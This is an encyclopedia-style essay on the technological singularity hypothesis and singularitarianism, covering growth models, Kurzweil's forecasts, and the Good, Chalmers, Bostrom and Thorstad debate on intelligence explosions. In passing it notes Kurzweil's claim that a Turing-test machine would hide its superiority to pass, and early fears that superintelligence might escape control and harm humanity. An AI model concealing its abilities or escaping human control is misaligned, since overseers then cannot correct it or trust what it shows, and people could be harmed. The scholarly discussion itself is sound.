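# The Technological Singularity and Singularitarianism in Business Ethics and the Philosophy of Technology

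## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what singularitarians believe

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by ever faster growth in some quantity, usually machine intelligence. In the best-known version, people build AI systems that help design better AI systems, those systems help design still better ones, and the process soon produces a superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 2000s, and philosophers have since debated it at length.

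The singularity hypothesis is a forecast that evidence can support or weaken. Singularitarians accept the forecast that a singularity is likely, but they also make the value judgement that it can be good and commit to bringing it about safely.

### The parts of a singularity hypothesis

People use the term "singularity" for many different forecasts, so a general definition helps. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes one from Amnon Eden and colleagues, who edited a 2012 volume of essays on the subject. On this definition, a singularity hypothesis claims that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

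The quantity that grows could be economic output or the pace of invention. Thorstad picks the general intelligence of artificial agents, and supposes that it grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. This choice assumes that general intelligence is coherent and that machines can have more or less of it. Several commentators doubt that, and Thorstad grants it only for the sake of argument.

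Most advocates think the discontinuity requires machines that surpass people, not just match them. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If things go well, such machines might make uploading possible, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there, but they could also make humanity extinct or irrelevant.

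### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "accelerating" in the definition is ambiguous because growth rates can be measured in two ways, and growth can accelerate by one measure while staying constant by the other. Relative growth is the percentage change, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the amount added, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 3.

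Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the yearly increase gets larger but the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate also rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

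| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

For the first ten years an observer could hardly tell the columns apart. The hyperbolic one follows the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the year. Its first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5, the next 2.5, and the whole endless series of doublings fits into 20 years. A single equation covers all three cases:

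dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the quantity, k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1 and hyperbolic when p is above 1. The table's last column uses p = 2 and k = 1/20. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. The hypothesis depends on how far the quantity climbs before the formula fails.

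Exponential growth can be too slow for what advocates have in mind. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty. Chalmers models an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence, with an exponential curve, but the more common model is hyperbolic. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

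A singularity hypothesis also requires growth to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, not just to be accelerating now. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population in which the number of people became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

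### From Good to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists borrowed it for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann gave no particular cause for it other than technical progress.

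The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a cause for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later writers have sometimes omitted this condition when quoting the passage.

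The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its name. The earliest use of the term recorded in the SF Dictionary, a historical dictionary of science fiction, is from his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature of the event, whatever its source. It might come from computers that become aware, from large networks that do so together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought people would then have to discard their models of the world, much as an animal has no model that covers human affairs. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

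The inventor Ray Kurzweil presents the singularity as the next stage of a very long trend. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out a "law of accelerating returns" that runs from the first living cells to the computer industry and leads to the singularity before the middle of this century. Unlike Vinge, who expected the human era to end, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and holds that the resulting civilisation will still be human. His growth curve is also milder than Bostrom's. He describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve gets steeper in percentage terms but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil says plainly that the change only appears to be a rupture, as seen by people with unenhanced minds.

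### Three meanings of the word

These accounts of the singularity differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the main organiser of early singularitarianism, sorted the discussion into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

One school uses "singularity" to mean runaway machine intelligence. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI-driven gains in software, chip technology and chip production, and examines which of them an intelligence explosion would need.

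Another school uses "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, since anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as it does. Such a horizon depends on where the observer stands. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues point out in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that we should expect it to recede as time passes.

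The remaining school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change in general. It holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future developments.

Yudkowsky argues in a MIRI post that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts two of the schools. The horizon school rules out such predictions, and the runaway school expects progress to outpace the old curve. The categories fit ideas better than people. Yudkowsky places Vinge in the horizon school, but in his 1993 essay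 Vinge calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity.

Some people also use "singularity" more loosely. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood complains about Singularity University, which has offered courses on "exponential technology" since 2008. There the word means little more than the disruption that follows when a new product overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. A company can believe in this kind of singularity without believing anything about superintelligence.

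### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", a definition that requires only a belief about the future. He belonged to the Extropians, a circle of mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts around the magazine *Extropy*.

Yudkowsky wanted a word for a movement. By his own account, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, he asked Plus for ownership of the word "singularitarian", received it, and defined it "to involve activism". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky also gives rough percentages for levels of commitment, with 25 percent for helping when an occasion happens to arise, 50 percent for looking for occasions, and 80 percent for planning and creating them.

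Yudkowsky sets two further conditions for being a singularitarian. The singularity must be a natural event that people cause with technology, which excludes anyone hoping to trigger a religious apocalypse. It must also be for everybody, so a person who wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind is not a singularitarian, though they may be working towards a singularity. Yudkowsky does not require altruism, only a willingness to share the fate of the majority.

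Safety became central somewhat later. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the announcement of an early mailing list, gives the aim as bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible", and the *Principles* use the same phrase. Yudkowsky reasoned that someone would sooner or later build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, that it was better for the superintelligence to come first, and that delay would condemn living people to die of old age. But the 2001 revision of the *Principles* already allows that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms. By then Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence. A later paper from the institute he co-founded, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the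 risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The current sense of "singularitarian", an activist for a *safe* singularity, dates from this shift toward safety.

The older and weaker senses of "singularitarian" have stayed in use. Kurzweil defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which doesn't require activism. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* reports that some people apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

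Singularitarianism grew out of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, and many people hold both views. More (2001), who founded Extropianism, describes transhumanism as seeking to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. That goal doesn't require a sudden break, so a transhumanist may hope for longer lives and better memories from steady medical progress and care little about superintelligence. Singularitarians put creating greater-than-human intelligence first and expect much of what other transhumanists hope for to follow from it.

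A person can expect superintelligence without being a singularitarian, and may dread it or try to stop it. Vinge was close to this position. He thought the singularity would come if it was possible, but that the era after it could be "pretty bad", and he wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

### The chain of claims

The full singularitarian view, as Kurzweil and the early activists put it forward, joins several claims that are easy to run together:

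- Technological trends accelerate, and will go on doing so. Kurzweil has the rate of major technical innovation doubling every decade.
- Machines come to improve machines, and the gains compound. Once AI systems can do engineering, they can work on their own designs, and each round makes the next one faster.
- The economy changes beyond recognition. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, foresees tiny robots that help to overcome poverty and pollution; Vinge expected automation to climb into higher and higher jobs until mass technological unemployment finally arrived.
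- People merge with the machines and are better off for it. In Kurzweil's account, machines in the bloodstream extend the brain, and the nonbiological part of human intelligence eventually predominates.
- The outcome is inevitable, or people ought to pursue it.

Each claim can be true or false independently of some of the others. Von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress without referring to self-improving machines. The runaway school's argument requires the feedback loop but not smooth historical curves. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence and thinks some weaker claims about AI and economic growth deserve serious consideration, but denies that self-improvement would then make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent. Automation could transform the economy without anyone merging with machines. Merging could also come first, since Vinge thought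 that enhancing people through better links with computers was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing.

The last item in the list combines two claims, one about what will happen and one about what people should do. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable but did not share the enthusiasm for it. He argued that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first, though he thought people had some freedom to set the starting conditions. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the singularity but denied that it was destined. He wrote in the *Principles* that it happens because people go out and make it happen, which is why he asked them to work on it.

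## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating technological trends

Kurzweil reads his dates off the smooth curves of technical progress, and his reason for trusting those curves is the law of accelerating returns.

### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil derives the law from two feedback loops. First, people use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools bring the following generation sooner, and technology grows exponentially. Second, success attracts more money for research, which increases the growth rate itself. The computer industry, for example, consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s but had revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005, and its research budgets grew accordingly.

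The performance of any single technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening near a limit. Kurzweil claims that engineers then switch to a different approach, which starts its own S-curve. The envelope, the line running along the tops of all these curves, keeps rising even though each curve levels off.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over.

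Kurzweil also applies the law to the overall pace of invention, which he thinks doubles every decade. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he concludes that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 pace. (A fixed ten-year doubling time gives about 15,000, but he thinks the doubling time is shrinking.) The first 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the next 20 years' worth would take 7. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this schedule soon becomes absurd if it continues. It would if the time halved at every step, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on never exceeds 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. But with a ten-year doubling time, the next two steps would take about 4.7 and 3.5 years, and progress would stay finite at every date.

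### Why Kurzweil expects no infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord explains Kurzweil's preference for double-exponential growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this equation to one with a growth exponent above 1:

dA/dt = kA log A

Here the percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises slowly as A rises. The growth is double-exponential because the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every decade, A reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty and 100 million after thirty. After a century it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which is still finite.

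Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed this kind of growth. He also found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The same equation appears in models of machine self-improvement.

Kurzweil's later figures for computing don't show the double exponential. In 2005 he put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about a year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he puts it at about sixteen months and calculates that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it about 260,000 times. Exponential growth over such a long period is remarkable, but a double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink, and it has lengthened.

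### The dates in 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on an estimate that a computer needs about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second to match the human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and $1,000 machines by 2020. He also expected brain scanning to supply the software by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

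Kurzweil dated the singularity by extending the hardware curve further. In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, he set the date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The research group AI Impacts asks in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* why that threshold should mark a break in history, since the events he predicts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive.

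The 2024 book keeps both dates but changes what Kurzweil predicts for them. He still ties 2029 to the Turing test, but adds that a machine able to pass would by then far exceed the best humans in most fields and would have to hide its superiority to pass. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, points to a dialogue at the end of the book in which Kurzweil agrees that a neural network will "exceed all human capabilities by 2029", a much stronger claim. Kurzweil now predicts that by 2045 people will have expanded their minds millions of times over by merging with computers. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor.

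### Choosing milestones by hindsight

Kurzweil's longest chart covers the whole history of life. It plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line.

Critics suspect that the line in Kurzweil's plot of historical events reflects how people remember history. Kurzweil replies that his choice of events doesn't matter, because fifteen independent lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. But all the compilers lived at about the same time and knew the recent past best. Anyone who names as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from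 the previous nine thousand, will produce such a line. The line will also converge on the compiler's own time, so a scholar with the same habits in 1700 would have found events accelerating towards 1700.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who condensed the lists into 28 milestones that Kurzweil reproduces, tried to use them to test whether the trend is exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis calculates that an exponential trend requires more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire 20th century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he points out that the exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared, while an S-curve implies the next one around 2033. This counts against the chart, but not decisively, because smartphones, CRISPR gene editing and deep learning all spread in those years, and a future compiler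 might count any of them as a milestone.

### S-curves that look exponential

The hindsight objection doesn't touch measurements such as computing power per dollar, where nobody has to decide which events matter. Modis's main objection does. He argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

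X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost identical to an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 percent higher. At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is 15 percent, which Modis takes as the point where nobody could confuse the two. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high.

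Kurzweil accepts that the exponential trends he describes will eventually flatten, but he thinks their limits are high enough that the singularity will come first. He also expects new S-curves to replace those that level off. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

Modis then estimates how much growth is left. Kurzweil says that technology is now at the "knee" of the curve, where growth turns explosive. An exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the graph is rescaled. Modis therefore takes the knee to mean the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He places that moment at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, based on US oil production, computer chips and world population, which leaves room for at most a fourteenfold increase.

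This part of the argument is much weaker. Three cases can't show that a technology at a millionth of its ceiling would leave society unaffected, and early data give almost no indication of where a ceiling lies. Modis's own ceilings have proved too low. He thought that internet use in the United States had peaked at 72 percent of the population, and it is now above 90 percent. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from 2012, when the largest had about 3 billion, but Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion. US oil production, his example of a maturing S-curve, rose to new records once drillers adopted fracking, much as Kurzweil's account of successive technologies would suggest.

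### The population forecast for 2026

The 1960 forecast by von Foerster and colleagues shows how a long and close fit can fail. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, when N becomes infinite. For 1975, the denominator is 51.87 raised to the power 0.99, or about 49.9, so the formula predicts 3.6 billion people. For 2020, it predicts 26.6 billion.

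In 1975, fifteen years after publication, the actual population was about 4 billion, which was higher than the formula predicted. It was about 7.9 billion in 2020 and about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.9 percent for 1975 and 14 percent for 2020. Actual population growth peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. The forecasters could not have predicted that choice from two thousand years of population totals. Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite, but it could fail in the same way, because a fitted curve does not show when the causes of a trend will change.

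### From chips to intelligence

Even a reliable trend in chip performance would not establish a trend in intelligence. Hardware performance that doubles every two years improves by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years. Thorstad asks in what sense machine intelligence could have grown that much. Ord notes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, so nobody can plot the curve that Kurzweil's conclusion depends on. The hardware trend has also depended on a fast-growing research effort, because each doubling takes more work than the last.

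Kurzweil replied in 2005 that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that scientists would get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, using scanners that were also improving exponentially. AI instead advanced when developers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without a detailed model of the brain. Cheap computing made this practical, so Kurzweil was right that hardware mattered, and he deserves credit for saying so when many researchers disagreed. But a given increase in computing power doesn't produce a fixed increase in ability, so a forecast of when computers will reach a certain speed is only a rough guide to when AI will have a certain ability.

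### How the predictions have done

According to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s. He graded them himself. The table checks some of the predictions with target dates that he made in 2005.

| Prediction | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 10^16 calculations per second | Around 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this in 2011 |
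| The same speed for $1,000 | 2020 | Short by a factor of about 200 on consumer graphics cards, at standard precision |
| Ability to overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically | 2010s | Did not happen |
| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2010–2015 | Highly effective weight-loss drugs from 2021, which work mainly by reducing appetite |
| Effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | None |
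| Tabletop devices that make almost any product | 2020s | None so far |
| A computer that passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Passed in five-minute conversations in 2025 |

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate for computing and least accurate for medicine and manufacturing, where faster computers don't eliminate the time needed for patient trials and work with physical materials. The Turing test result also needs qualifying, because Kurzweil has a bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than those of other versions.

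The prediction for 2029 looks far stronger than it did in 2005. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the programming and research at the companies that build them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR found that public models can complete tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The models succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, so their reliability still lags well behind their peak ability. Machines have passed the best humans in some fields but have not exceeded "all human capabilities".

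Most forecasters still expect general human-level AI later than Kurzweil does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May. It asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. To count, a commercially available system had to meet two conditions:

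- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement comes, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

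This milestone is much harder than the Turing test, which a machine could pass without being able to do most jobs, so the gap between 2029 and 2050 partly reflects different definitions. It is easier than exceeding all human capabilities, including physical skills, which is the stronger version of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. On that version, he is more than twenty years ahead of the median expert. He also expects the singularity before the median expert expects AGI.

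The panel rated how important AI will be by 2040, though it was not asked about a singularity. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance to the top level of the ten-level scale, which is comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent.

The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines 2023–2026*, which tracks individual forecasters, found that everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

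## The argument that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Unlike Kurzweil's argument, Good's does not rely on fitted curves.

I. J. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines is too strong. Such a machine might design one that is only slightly better, take decades to do it, or produce a successor that can't design a better one itself. Much of the later debate is about these possibilities.

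### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the reasoning that Good left compressed. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. But people designed it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises:

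- There will be human-level AI before long, at least as intelligent as an average person.
- If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. An inability to design better machines would not count as a defeater, so the condition doesn't make the argument trivial.

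Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The philosopher John Searle and others object that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

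The step past human level depends on an "extendible" method, meaning one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but not by an extendible method. Brain simulation isn't extendible on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is extendible, and developers used it to build today's leading systems. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, machines outperform the best people in some fields, so the premises about reaching and passing human level look more plausible than when he wrote. Most of the dispute is about the step to superintelligence.

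### The proportionality thesis

For that step Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but their intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started. Good's passage is equally consistent with both cases.

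The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers's argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single measurable thing. It might use programming ability instead, if better programmers can write systems that program better still. Other abilities would then explode too, provided they rise with programming ability. He calls the possible lack of such a link a "correlation obstacle".

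He supports the thesis only briefly. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He also argues that relatively small differences in design ability have large effects even among humans. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

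Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the infancy of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. If the comparison is about design ability throughout, it still fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

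These objections remove the evidence for the proportionality thesis, though they don't show that it is false. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers calls it a "mild disappointment" that none of them focused on the thesis, since the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

He also passes on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could teach others to be better teachers still, leading to a teaching explosion that nobody actually expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better than a colleague needn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the human brain limits how far the process could go. AI designers, unlike teachers, can enlarge or rebuild the thing they are trying to improve. That avoids the limits of the brain but doesn't establish proportionality.

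### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) approaches the same step by asking how much effort each gain in intelligence would take. Thorstad gives his formula as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

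Bostrom supposes that researchers working at a constant rate double a system's intelligence every 18 months. Constant effort can do this only if recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, halves each time intelligence doubles. The system then begins to contribute to its own design, in proportion to its intelligence. If its contribution starts out equal to the researchers', intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months, which is the timetable Thorstad reports.

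The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. The cases in the table have the same starting point and the same growth in effort, and differ only in that assumption.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence doubles after | It grows a thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
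| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

Early progress would do little to distinguish these cases, so Bostrom needs independent reasons to expect low recalcitrance. He suggests that engineers could simplify the first working brain simulation, feed a system more knowledge (his example is the whole Library of Congress), or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees no reason why the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. He adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. That remark looks weak now, because training on vast amounts of text turned out to be one of the main sources of progress in AI. But this training did not produce superintelligence in one leap, which is consistent with Thorstad's point.

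Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, or that AI might improve rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

That leaves the 18-month doubling, which Bostrom takes roughly from Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that chip capacity isn't intelligence, and that the effort behind its growth was far from constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research. On this evidence, recalcitrance rose, whereas Bostrom's timetable requires it to fall.

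### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. The first is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict one. Growth that keeps accelerating until machines are as much more intelligent than people as people are than mice would be extraordinary, so he gives it a low probability until someone produces strong evidence that goes beyond showing it is physically possible.

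Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. Besides semiconductors, he cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad thinks machines would also run short of easy ideas, even if they coped better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

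Bottlenecks are another reason self-improvement might not cause an intelligence explosion. If a job takes ten hours and machines can speed up nine of them without limit, the job still takes at least one hour, so it gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Some software may be approaching the best possible performance, and hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more productive overnight.

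Chips also face physical and financial limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think human intelligence is anywhere near them. If he is right, physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion but wouldn't prevent one from starting.

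Thorstad's remaining reason is that performance rises more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five fields, performance grew only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted in 2010 that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. The survey can't settle the question until someone identifies which measure tracks the ability to design AI.

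### The defenders' replies

The most damaging reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. A commenter makes this point under *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper. Acceleration depends on whether the machines' research output grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

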